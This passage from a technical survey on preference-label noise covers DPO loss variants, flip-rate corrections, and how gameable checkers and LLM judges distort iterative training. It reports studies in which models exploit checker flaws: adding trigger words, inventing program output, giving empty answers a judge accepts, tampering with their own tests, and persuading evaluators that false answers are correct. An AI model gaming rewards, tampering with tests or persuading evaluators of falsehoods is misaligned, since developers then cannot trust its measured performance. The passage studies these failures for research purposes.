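Flipped and correct pairs cancel out only if they pull on the same things in the model. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study a simplified model in which this is easy to see. Each response $y$ has a list of numerical features $\psi(y)$, the model has a weight for each feature in a list $\theta$, and the probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{\psi(y)\cdot\theta}$. Training on a pair moves the weights along the difference in features

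$$v = \psi(y_c) - \psi(y_r)$$

Flipping the label shifts the pair's gradient by $\beta v$, whatever the model has learned so far, because the weight before the flip and the weight in the opposite direction after it always add up to 1 (0.12 and 0.88 in the example above). A flip therefore does little harm if the two responses have similar features, and more harm the more they differ.

Yang and colleagues use this to defend against an attacker who flips up to $K$ labels. Their program removes the $K$ pairs with the largest feature differences before training, without trying to identify the false labels. The method also removes good data, as they acknowledge, and the pairs it removes are the most influential when correctly labelled.

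If a thousand pairs differ in the same feature and a minority of their labels are flipped, the model still learns the preference that most of the labels support. If a pair has a feature that no other pair shares, no other label counteracts its own, and the model can learn that label completely even if it is false. A language model is somewhere between these two cases. The labels of many pairs about drawing balls from a bag may depend on whether the first ball is put back, but a large model can also recognise individual prompts and memorise the label for each.

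*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that neural networks learn general patterns first and fit noisy examples later. If so, correctly labelled pairs mostly outweigh a flipped pair early in training, and the model memorises the flipped pair later. This is a reason not to train for many passes over the same pairs.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *CompassDPO* when they trained Pythia 2.8B for three passes over a set of safety comparisons. The 30 per cent of pairs with the largest gradients in each batch accounted for a growing share of the total gradient, while the model's accuracy in ranking held-out pairs stagnated or fell. This does not show that wrong labels caused the decline, because pairs with a high loss include difficult ones with correct labels.

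### Losses that assume a flip rate

If a developer knows that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped at random, the loss can take this into account. Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two versions. They credit the *conservative* loss to Mitchell:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

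This has the same form as the loss that Xie, Goyal and colleagues applied to visit counts, but with the same $\varepsilon$ for every pair. If all the labels agree, the margin settles at $\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$ instead of growing without limit.

The conservative loss does not undo flips. If 30 per cent of the labels are flipped, plain DPO settles at a margin of 0.85 on features that many pairs share. The conservative loss with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ effectively adds a second round of flips, so the better response gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 and the margin settles at 0.32.

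Chowdhury and colleagues' own *robust* loss subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is $1.125\,\ell(m) - 0.125\,\ell(-m)$. Over nine correct labels and one flipped label, the $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel and the average is exactly $\ell(m)$, the loss that clean labels would give. In the example with a margin of 2, a correct pair's weight rises from 0.12 to 0.24 and a flipped pair's from 0.88 to 1.01. The net push is 0.9 × 0.244 − 0.1 × 1.006 = 0.119, the same as without flips.

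The robust loss corrects for flipped labels on average but makes each update noisier. Under the theory's assumptions, which include a known flip rate $\varepsilon$ and a simple model like the one above, it needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many when 10 per cent of labels are flipped, 6.25 times at 30 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent.

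The robust loss also makes memorising worse. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weight of a pair never falls below 0.125, however large its margin, and the loss has no lower bound. A model that can memorise individual pairs will therefore keep increasing the margins of all pairs at a steady rate, including the flipped ones.

### Experiments with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses on film reviews. GPT-2 Large completed the openings of reviews from the IMDb website, and a sentiment classifier scored pairs of completions to determine which was more positive. They trained on 10,000 pairs with a clear difference in score, both with clean labels and with 40 per cent of the labels flipped at random. After 1,000 steps, DPO on clean labels produced reviews with an average sentiment score of 0.99. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, DPO reached 0.88, the conservative loss 0.83,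 IPO 0.82 and the robust loss 0.99.

Plain DPO did surprisingly well with 40 per cent of its labels wrong. Sentiment is a simple feature that every pair shares, which makes this about the best case for correct labels to outweigh flipped ones. IPO's low score is unsurprising, because IPO limits the margin but still gives each flipped pair a target on the wrong side of zero.

In a harder test, reported in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026), Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model for two passes on 19,852 general comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset, with $\beta = 0.01$ and three runs per setting. A reward model then compared the trained models' answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. The conservative and robust losses were given the true flip rate. The table gives the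 win rates in per cent, where 50 means as good as DPO without added flips.

| Loss | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Robust | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| Conservative | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |

Flipping 10 per cent of the labels lowered DPO's score by about 4 points, and flipping 30 per cent lowered it by more than 15. The robust loss recovered part of this drop. If the theory applies here, the robust loss with 30 per cent of labels flipped has only as much evidence as about 3,200 clean pairs, which may be why its score still fell to 40.0. The conservative loss did worse than plain DPO throughout, as expected if it adds to the flips.

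Other work suggests a larger effect. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which raising the share of flipped labels by 10 percentage points could lower the win rate by 30 per cent. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, flipping the first 10 per cent of labels lowered it by 8 per cent. The size of the effect probably depends a good deal on the task, the length of training and what the model is compared against.

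The robust loss can also beat DPO when nobody has deliberately flipped any labels. In Liu and colleagues' safety experiments, Llama 3 8B had a win rate of 69.2 per cent after DPO, 70.2 after IPO, 59.5 after the conservative loss and 82.1 after the robust one. The original labels presumably contain mistakes, and the robust loss may have corrected for them. A simpler explanation is that this model needed a stronger push towards safe answers. Compared with DPO, the robust loss adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the weight of every pair and the conservative loss subtracts $\varepsilon$, so the same ranking would then appear even with perfect labels. A run of plain DPO with more steps or a higher learning rate would help to separate the two explanations.

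### What a single flip rate misses

Both losses assume that one response in each pair is better and that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Labels from a checker violate the first assumption, because neither response is better in most of the pairs it mislabels.

Luo and colleagues give each pair a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the probability that its label gives the true preference instead of the opposite. A sound pair has a weight of 1, a flipped pair 0 and a tied pair ½. With the checker error rates used earlier, a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time yields about as many tied pairs as sound ones and almost no flipped pairs. The average weight is about 0.75, which does not match the weight of any individual pair.

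A developer could set $\varepsilon$ to 0.003, the share of flipped pairs, but the robust loss would hardly differ from DPO. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.25 to allow for the ties would be worse. If the ties arise because a matcher tends to reject percentages, the robust loss would add about 0.5 to the gradient weight of each such pair and train the model to prefer fractions more strongly than plain DPO does.

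Errors that depend on the responses cause similar problems in flipped pairs. Suppose an LLM judge picks the worse response in 60 per cent of the pairs where the better one is shorter, and makes no mistakes elsewhere. If the better response is shorter in a third of all pairs, the overall flip rate is 20 per cent. On that third, plain DPO settles at a margin of −0.41, in favour of the worse response. The robust loss with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ settles at −0.69. It corrects for too few flips in this group, and because most of the group's labels are wrong, the correction strengthens the false preference.

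Simulations by Luo and colleagues show the same limitation. They represented the true preference as a direction in feature space, generated comparisons from it, and measured the angle between the true and estimated directions. When label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the average angle was 0.591 for DPO and 0.592 for the robust loss, compared with 0.153 when the labels were clean. The robust loss brought the strength of the estimated preference closer to the true value but did not improve its direction.

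### Correcting each pair separately

A natural next step is to estimate a flip probability for each pair. Xu and colleagues do this with a logistic regression that uses the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the model and their implicit rewards. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the estimate for pair $i$ and $q_i = \sigma(m_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the labelled order, the loss is

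$$-\log\big((1-\varepsilon_i)\,q_i + \varepsilon_i(1-q_i)\big)$$

The gradient weight is the DPO weight multiplied by

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,q_i}{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,q_i + \varepsilon_i}$$

At $\varepsilon_i = 0.1$, a pair whose label the model contradicts by a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.43, compared with 0.88 under DPO. At a margin of 4, the weight is 0.12, compared with 0.98. Pairs that strongly contradict what the model has learned therefore lose influence, whereas under DPO they would gain it. At $\varepsilon_i = 0.5$ the pair has no effect, and above that its effect reverses.

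The features used by Xu and colleagues have the same values whichever response is labelled as chosen. For example, their length features are the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between the lengths. The regression can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when the responses differ a lot in length, but not that labels tend to favour the longer response. This version of the method cannot represent the many biases described earlier that have a direction, such as an annotator's preference for longer responses or a matcher's bias against percentages.

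Luo and colleagues first train a model with plain DPO, then estimate each pair's reliability from how strongly the model's preference contradicts the label. Pairs with no contradiction, or only a mild one, keep a weight of 1. Pairs with a strong contradiction get less weight, and in some settings the method reverses their labels. Training then continues with the new weights.

In the language model experiment, models trained with this method at 10, 20 and 30 per cent flips won 53.4, 53.7 and 55.1 per cent of comparisons against a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. PLC-DPO, an alternative method that mixes the loss for each label with the loss for its reverse, did about equally well. Both methods also beat DPO with no added flips, with win rates of 52.8 and 53.8 per cent.

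Finding the flipped pairs may not be what helped. PLC-DPO applied its corrections almost evenly across pairs, so they fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. Luo and colleagues' method targeted flipped pairs better, but it found only about 30 per cent of them and also marked 11 to 13 per cent of the correct pairs. Perhaps both methods mainly limit the influence of pairs the model cannot fit.

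Any such method is also limited when each pair has only one label. If the true margin between two responses is $d$, and the label is initially as likely to be flipped as clean, Luo and colleagues prove that even the best test misjudges whether the label was flipped with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. This is 12 per cent for a margin of 2 and 50 per cent for a tie. The result applies to Bradley–Terry labels, where even an unbiased annotator can sometimes prefer the weaker response. With a checker, re-examining the answers could show whether the label is correct, but a tied pair still has a true margin of zero, so the model's margin does not reveal that the label is meaningless.

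A more serious problem for automatic labels is that the model used to judge them was trained on them. Luo and colleagues' proofs assume that the first round of training gets the direction of the preference roughly right, and they note that label flips tied to a feature can prevent this even when they are a minority. If a checker consistently rejects some kind of correct answer, the model may learn to reject it too, and the few correctly labelled pairs then look like mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report a comparable result from preference-based reinforcement learning. In some settings, feature-dependent noise significantly degraded a leading noise-robust method, and a method that did not try to remove noise often did better. Labels from another source, such as a small set of human judgements, could provide an independent check.

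### Reinforcement learning on noisy scores

When a developer trains on the checker's scores directly, random errors have a simpler effect. Let $a$ and $b$ again be the false positive and false negative rates. A wrong response has an average score of $a$ and a right one has an average score of $1-b$. Reinforcement learning methods that compare each response with the average of its group respond only to the difference, which is $1-a-b$. As Gupta and Joshi explain, this factor scales the learning signal. At 5 and 10 per cent it is 0.85, for easy and hard prompts alike. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns the opposite of what the developer wants. (Some methods also divide by the spread of scores in the group, which changes the size of the signal further.)

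The same factor applies to pairs if the developer draws two responses at random and keeps them only when their scores differ. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, a draw yields a sound pair with probability $2p(1-p)(1-a)(1-b)$ and a flipped one with probability $2p(1-p)ab$. The difference is $2p(1-p)(1-a-b)$. But developers usually take a fixed number of pairs from each prompt that yields any, so tied pairs replace sound ones. With the same error rates, the excess of sound pairs over flipped pairs is 85 per cent of the set when the model succeeds half the time, but only 51 per cent when it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

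Reinforcement learning probably has two other advantages. It does not give an error more weight when the error conflicts with the model's preferences, and it keeps sampling new responses, so a random mistake rarely recurs and the model has little chance to memorise it.

Some of the experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey suggest that training can tolerate a lot of noise. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. Plesner and colleagues flipped the scores of whole groups of responses, and with up to 15 per cent of groups flipped, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run.

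Other results are less encouraging. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30 per cent, although a factor of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of individual scores instead of whole groups, the loss was 3.0 to 4.7 points. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Their set-up left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of updates, and a short test suggested that restoring it would recover about 6 points.

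The two kinds of error can also have different effects at the same factor. Rad and colleagues trained models to write code at a factor of 0.3, and the models scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 without errors. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. Accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

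The most impressive evidence of noise tolerance comes from a Qwen model on MATH-500, but random rewards can work almost as well as correct ones on that benchmark, so it is a poor test of tolerance. In another study in the survey, completely random rewards raised the score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had seen the questions in pretraining, since it could complete many of them from their opening words. On balance, reinforcement learning seems to withstand a moderate rate of random errors with some models, but the factor $1-a-b$ alone does not predict the final accuracy, and errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous than random ones.

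### When both responses become less likely

Training on a correctly labelled pair can still go wrong. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both probabilities can fall. In Pang and colleagues' run with plain DPO, the chosen solutions became less likely.

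Similar pairs make this more likely, as the simplified model with features shows. A small training step raises the score $\psi(y)\cdot\theta$ of every response $y$ in proportion to $\psi(y)\cdot v$. A response becomes more probable only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average over all responses.

In the pair A over C, the responses differ only in that A ends with "3/10" and C with "30 per cent". Suppose the only feature is the number of fractions in a response, which is three for A and two for C, so $v = 1$. Suppose also that the model gives A and C a probability of 0.2 each, and longer solutions with five fractions the remaining 0.6. The step raises the scores of A, C and the longer solutions by 3, 2 and 5 units, and the weighted average rise is 4. The log-probability of A therefore falls by 1 unit and that of C by 2, while that of the longer solutions rises by 1.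 The margin in favour of A has grown and the loss has fallen, but the model is now less likely to write A. This hardly matters if the longer solutions are right, but if they are wrong, the step has made a wrong answer more likely.

In A and C, nearly all the features are the same and cancel out, so training moves the model along the difference that remains. With a less similar pair, $v$ would include features peculiar to the chosen response, which would raise that response's score more than any other's. The smaller the difference, the further the weights must move along it to reach a given margin, and the more this affects other responses. A checker's labels worsen this effect because they set no limit on the margin.

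The step-level pairs from a search are similar by design. Both branches continue the same opening, so its probability cancels exactly in the margin and nothing in the loss keeps the opening likely. The branches may be only a few dozen tokens long, and the model probably represents them in similar ways because they follow the same context. Two annotated chatbot answers usually have much less in common.

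The likelihood term that Pang and colleagues added to DPO addresses the problem directly. IPO helps indirectly, because its target is finite and so the model does not have to move as far. A developer can also drop sibling steps that differ only in wording, which are often tied pairs anyway.

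## Repeated rounds with a checker that can be gamed

In a repeated procedure like that of Pang and colleagues, training can reinforce a false positive and make it more common in the next round, whereas the share of wrong labels in a fixed set of pairs does not change.

The lax checker described at the start accepts any response that contains the right fraction somewhere, so a model can fool it by ending with a long list of likely fractions. Suppose 2 per cent of rollouts contain such a list, and the checker wrongly accepts all of these but makes no other mistakes. If 1 per cent of rollouts are right, the checker accepts 3 per cent, and lists make up two thirds of the chosen responses. If half of the rollouts are right, it accepts 52 per cent, and lists make up only about 4 per cent of the chosen responses.

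The checker accepts both lists and right answers, so a list is never the rejected response and is never paired against a right answer. By the formula for spurious features, a list therefore predicts the label 83 per cent of the time when 1 per cent of rollouts are right, and 52 per cent of the time when half are.

### Three rounds in numbers

How far the lists spread depends on how training changes the next round's samples. In the simplest case, each round multiplies the odds of every accepted response, relative to the rejected ones, by the same factor. This follows from the formula for the best model under the penalised objective, because all accepted responses have the same reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this case as its baseline. The mix of right and wrong among the accepted responses to each prompt then stays the same, so a model only inherits the false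 positives it started with.

The table gives percentages of all rollouts, starting from 2 per cent lists and 1 per cent right answers. In one case, both have a factor of 10. In the other, lists spread faster, with a factor of 30 against 5 for right answers. These factors are invented.

| Round | Lists, equal factors | Right, equal factors | Lists, faster | Right, slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
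| 1 | 15.7 | 7.9 | 37.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 50.4 | 25.2 | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 64.6 | 32.3 | 99.6 | 0.2 |

With equal factors, the share of right answers rises from 1 to 32 per cent, though lists still make up two thirds of what the checker accepts. With unequal factors, the share of right answers peaks after one round and then falls below its starting level. The checker's pass rate climbs above 96 per cent in both cases, so a developer who watches only that number can't tell them apart.

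### Why one pattern spreads faster than correctness

The factors are probably unequal when one pattern works on every question. Different questions need different calculations, so a pair about drawing balls from a bag teaches the model little about compound interest, but every pair with a list on the chosen side pushes the model in the same direction.

Li and colleagues tested this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. The task was 64 products of single digits. For each product, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one, so its error rate stayed the same while the researchers varied how many products shared the same wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers had about 13 per cent of the probability that the model gave to accepted answers. After reinforcement learning, that share fell to 2.5 per cent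 when each wrong answer was accepted for only one product, and rose to 16 per cent when a single wrong answer was accepted for all 64. This difference disappeared when every product had its own parameters.

The 16 per cent is an average over ten runs that ended between 2 and 56 per cent, half of them below the starting value. With three times the learning rate, the share of the universal wrong answer rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average, while wrong answers that worked on only one product still became rarer. A wrong answer that works across prompts is therefore more likely to become common during training, but how common it becomes depends on the training settings.

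*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a larger departure from the baseline. After reinforcement learning on just 320 sampled responses per run, the checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. The share of accepted responses that were wrong rose from 56 to 98 per cent, whereas simple inheritance would have left it unchanged. These measures changed in the same directions in all five runs.

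### When a pattern pays

Wrong answers that work on few prompts become rarer because training pushes them down wherever the checker refuses them. One can work out where the balance lies for preference pairs. Let $q$ be the share of rollouts with some pattern, $s$ the chance that the checker accepts such a rollout, and $V$ the checker's pass rate over all rollouts. If every prompt has the same pass rate and supplies the same number of pairs, the pattern's shares of the chosen and the rejected responses are

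$$\frac{q\,s}{V} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{q\,(1-s)}{1-V}$$

The share among chosen responses is larger exactly when $s > V$, so a pattern gains from a round of pairs if the checker accepts responses with that pattern more often than it accepts the model's responses in general. Li and colleagues derive a similar threshold for reinforcement learning, with weights for how strongly training on one prompt affects another.

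For example, suppose that a pattern appears in 2 per cent of rollouts and the checker accepts it on 30 per cent of prompts. While the model passes 10 per cent of the time, the pattern makes up 6.0 per cent of the chosen responses and 1.6 per cent of the rejected ones. Once the model passes 60 per cent of the time, the pattern makes up 1.0 per cent of the chosen responses and 3.5 per cent of the rejected ones, so it is now rejected more often than it is chosen. This reversal never happens for a pattern that the checker always accepts.

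So a pattern that games the checker must earn reward reliably to be reinforced, and it has the best chance where honest successes are rare. It must also appear in the samples, because the checker can only reward what the model writes. Pang and colleagues drew about 225,000 samples per round, so a pattern with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample would appear in only about one round in five.

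### Planted triggers

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested these conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting flaws in an otherwise perfect checker. They used reinforcement learning, not DPO. The models had to add and subtract decimal numbers, and in the main experiments the checker also accepted any response that contained a trigger word. The table gives the percentage of new questions answered correctly.

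| Checker used in training | Qwen3 1.7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No flaw | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts a word associated with program code | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Refuses right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |

When the trigger was the polite word, the models added it and otherwise calculated much as before. Soon nearly every response passed, so there were no differences left to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising. (A developer who makes pairs would run out of rejected responses at the same point.) The word associated with code did far more damage because it changed how the models answered. They wrote a program and invented its output instead of doing the calculation.

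Systematic false negatives were nearly harmless by comparison, because the models learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected. Even when the checker rejected every correct answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, though later than usual.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of acceptable answers so that it lay entirely above or below the true value, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but the results got worse, especially for Olmo. A model trained with a one-sided range probably learns to overestimate or underestimate.

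To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, the researchers trained Olmo with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, one run per phrase. They measured how often the model used each phrase at the start, and whether its responses with the phrase were better or worse than average under a perfect checker. Common phrases that went with worse responses led to collapse. Phrases that went with better responses mostly led to a plateau, even when fairly rare, because the model picked them up while it learned to answer correctly. Rare phrases that went with worse responses tended to die out. One phrase that appeared in 12.8 per cent of the initial responses left the model with 2 per cent right answers. Another, which appeared in 5.9 per cent and had almost the same link to worse responses, left it with 89 per cent. Because each phrase had only one run, any single comparison is weak evidence.

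The experiments also support the other conditions. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word associated with code, and learned about as well as with a perfect checker. When that word worked only 80 per cent of the time, the smaller of the two main models began to collapse and then partly recovered. When it worked half the time, neither model exploited it. This fits the threshold, because a word that works half the time beats an initial honest success rate of 20 per cent but gives no advantage once the model gets more than half of its sums right.

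A trigger that fools the checker only half the time might spread more easily in preference optimisation than in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning updates the model after every small batch, so the trigger is compared with honest work at the model's current success rate. In preference optimisation, the developer labels a whole round of responses sampled before the model improves. Suppose 1 per cent of responses are correct and another 2 per cent contain a trigger that works half the time. The trigger then appears in half of the chosen responses but only about 1 per cent of the rejected ones, and the model trains on all of these pairs before the next round can correct anything. This arithmetic favours shorter rounds, but none of these studies tested them.

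Chance also affects whether a run collapses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used an LLM judge as the checker. Five of ten otherwise identical runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. The other five presumably never produced enough empty responses for training to make them common.

### Leaky tests without a common pattern

A planted trigger makes exploitation easy to study, but also easy to achieve. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines flaws that were already there. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with reinforcement learning on 250 small programming tasks. Five runs used the roughly three tests that come with each task, and five used about a hundred extra tests instead.

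The model trained on the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training. On new tasks, scored with the extra tests, it was only 0.20 points behind, and the statistical analysis indicated that a true gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. About 15 per cent of the programs that earned a reward failed the extra tests, both at the beginning and at the end of training. This share did not grow in two other model families, even when training ran for twice as many steps, although one of the longer experiments was too small to detect a modest rise.

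These flaws largely failed to meet the conditions. The checker reliably accepted the same wrong program, but each error worked only on its own task. For the task output that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. The model therefore had no single trick to learn, and correct responses were common, at about half of the total.

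The result is reassuring about errors of this kind, at this scale. It would be less so for a developer who turns the same samples into pairs. In 12 to 14 per cent of the groups of eight responses with at least one pass, every response that passed was a false positive. Any pair from such a group has a false positive as its chosen response, and a rule that takes a fixed number of pairs from each group gives these groups as much weight as the sound ones. (Only about half of the false positives were really wrong programs, as Gupta and Joshi noted.)

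### Repeated rounds of DPO

All the training experiments so far in this section used reinforcement learning. For preference optimisation, the closest test of whether a bias grows over rounds comes from *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). They used a reward model as the automatic judge and gave it a known weakness. They removed every pair with bold type or lists from a set of comparisons, then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted response always won. When list pairs made up 0.7 per cent of the data, the reward model's preference for responses with lists rose from 51 to 77.5 per cent. A similar share of bold-type pairs raised its preference for bold type from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

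A reward model with both biases then labelled responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In the offline version, the model wrote five responses to each of about 57,000 prompts and trained on the best and worst of each five. In the iterative version, the researchers split the prompts into three sets, and the model trained on one set wrote the responses for the next. The iterative model ended up using far more bold type and lists than the offline one. After its first round, with a third of the data, it already used about as much as the offline model did after all of it. Both versions used the same number of labels, so the extra formatting came from repeating the cycle.

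This may be partly because the researchers replaced the reference model after every round, as Pang and colleagues did, which resets the penalty for drift to zero. If each round moves the model a certain distance towards using bold type, three rounds can move it three times as far without any single round exceeding its limit.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) provides some evidence in the other direction. It reports no consistent sign of reward hacking in repeated DPO against a single reward model. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge stayed about the same, and truthfulness did not decline systematically. But tests like these would not have detected the change that Zhang and colleagues saw, because a model can fill its responses with bold headings without scoring lower.

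A further weakness of iterative DPO with an answer checker is that accepted responses are more often wrong on hard prompts. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped mathematics problems by how many samples it took to get both an accepted and a rejected response. Human experts judged a subset of the accepted responses and found 28 per cent wrong where two samples had been enough, 35 per cent where it took three or four, and 49 per cent where it took five to eight. LLM judges found much lower rates, from 7 to 24 per cent, which suggests that they missed many errors.

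Drawing more samples therefore produces more pairs, but a growing share of them come from prompts where an accepted response is likely to be wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, going from 2 to 16 samples per prompt tripled the number of pairs, from 5,246 to 16,241, yet the average benchmark score fell from 21.7 to 20.7. The drop is small and could have other causes. Rao and colleagues point out, for example, that the model has to change more to learn a response it would rarely write. Still, correct responses are rare on the hard prompts that need many samples, so a pattern that fools the checker would first appear in the data from those prompts.

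### Over-optimisation on a fixed set

A model trained on a fixed set of pairs never has its own outputs scored by the checker, but it can still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on human comparisons of summaries, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. They varied the penalty for drift and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

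Under all three losses, the models' win rate rose and then fell as they moved away from the reference model. With a weak penalty, the best model often appeared after only a quarter of a pass over the data. IPO, which sets a finite target for the margin, was less prone to this decline, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, declined almost at once.

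The decline occurred without a gamed checker or a reward model. As training widens the margins, it can still shift the probabilities of responses that appear in no pair, as in the example with A and C. Weak models also relied more on length, but correcting for length did not remove the decline. The usual training statistics did not reveal it either, because the loss and the accuracy in ranking pairs were poor indicators of the win rate.

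Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, trace some failures of this kind to responses that appear in very few pairs. They distinguish two types of reward hacking:

- In Type I, a poor response wins one of its few comparisons by chance, and training makes it much more likely.
- In Type II, a good response loses by chance, and a model that used to favour it stops doing so.

A single comparison is weak evidence under Bradley–Terry, but DPO widens the margin as if the label were certain. For examples with only three possible responses, Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO and IPO have at least a 10 per cent chance of falling well short of the best model, however many pairs there are in total. On a true reward scale of 0 to 1, the loss is more than 0.15 for Type I and 0.1 for Type II. Staying close to the initial model does not prevent either type, and adding a likelihood term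 like the one Pang and colleagues used does not prevent Type II.

These are worst cases, and "hacking" is a strong word for bad luck, but they show that another round corrects random errors and entrenches repeatable ones. If the model has learned to favour a poor response because of one lucky label, it will write that response often in the next round. New human labels will then mostly go against the response and correct the mistake. If the label came from a flaw in a checker, the checker will pass every new copy.

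### Habits inherited from training traces

A fixed dataset can also supply the first condition for exploitation, a model that already produces the pattern. Gupta and Joshi report a study by Khalifa and colleagues in which six models first learned to imitate another model's worked solutions, only 1.2 per cent of which contained hacking. The models then went through reinforcement learning in an environment where they could tamper with their own tests. Two began tampering within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all. Two of eight models without the imitation stage also learned to hack, but their true performance only levelled off.

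The difference between two out of six and two out of eight is negligible, so the study provides little evidence that the traces made hacking more common, though they may have made it worse when it happened. The choice of model seems to have mattered more, since both affected models were Qwen models and a Llama model of similar size was unaffected.

The same thing could happen with off-policy pairs, though these experiments didn't test it. When another model writes the chosen responses and a flawed checker selects them, they can contain tricks that the model in training would never have produced. One pass of DPO over such pairs might do little visible harm but still raise a trick's frequency from one response in a million to one in a thousand. The next round of on-policy sampling would then produce it hundreds of times.

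A round or two without gaming does not rule it out later. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a model's early attempts to tamper with its evaluation failed and it stopped trying, but it later tried again and succeeded. This rebound was most likely when reward was hard to earn honestly. By the end, one model was hacking in 99.9 per cent of its responses and solving 1.2 per cent of the problems.

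### Flattery and persuasion as triggers

People who compare responses can also be gamed, under the same conditions. Models can already flatter, sound confident and argue for a wrong answer. Annotators reward these behaviours more when they can't easily check the facts, which is also when honest work has the least advantage. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training taught a model to persuade evaluators that false answers were correct, but didn't teach it to answer correctly.

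The trigger works much less reliably on people. In the comparisons that Sharma and colleagues analysed, no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. If agreeing with the user raises that chance from 50 to 56 per cent, the DPO margin for agreement settles at log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. If a checker always accepts the trigger, the margin can grow without limit. Small preferences can still add up if the developer replaces the reference model after each round and annotators keep rewarding the same trait.

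An annotator can also compare a list of twenty fractions with a plain correct answer and choose the plain one, whereas the lax checker never compares responses. She may choose wrongly when the trick is a fluent argument, because she can't see the fault in the text.

An LLM judge can reproduce a human preference in a stronger and more consistent form, which makes it easier to exploit than the people it replaces. In human votes from Chatbot Arena that Zhang and colleagues examined, 7.6 per cent of the preferred responses contained bold type, against 4.5 per cent of the others. In a large set of GPT-4's verdicts, the figures were 32.1 and 9.3 per cent. By the formula for spurious features, bold type would predict the human label 51.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4's label 61 per cent of the time. Some of the difference may come from the data, because the responses in the two sets came from different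 models. An LLM judge is also cheap enough that a developer can afford many more rounds.

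## Testing and correcting a set of pairs

A developer can find many of these faults before training starts and most of the others while it runs. Having people read some pairs is a sensible first step, because the later tests need human verdicts for comparison.

### Reading a random sample

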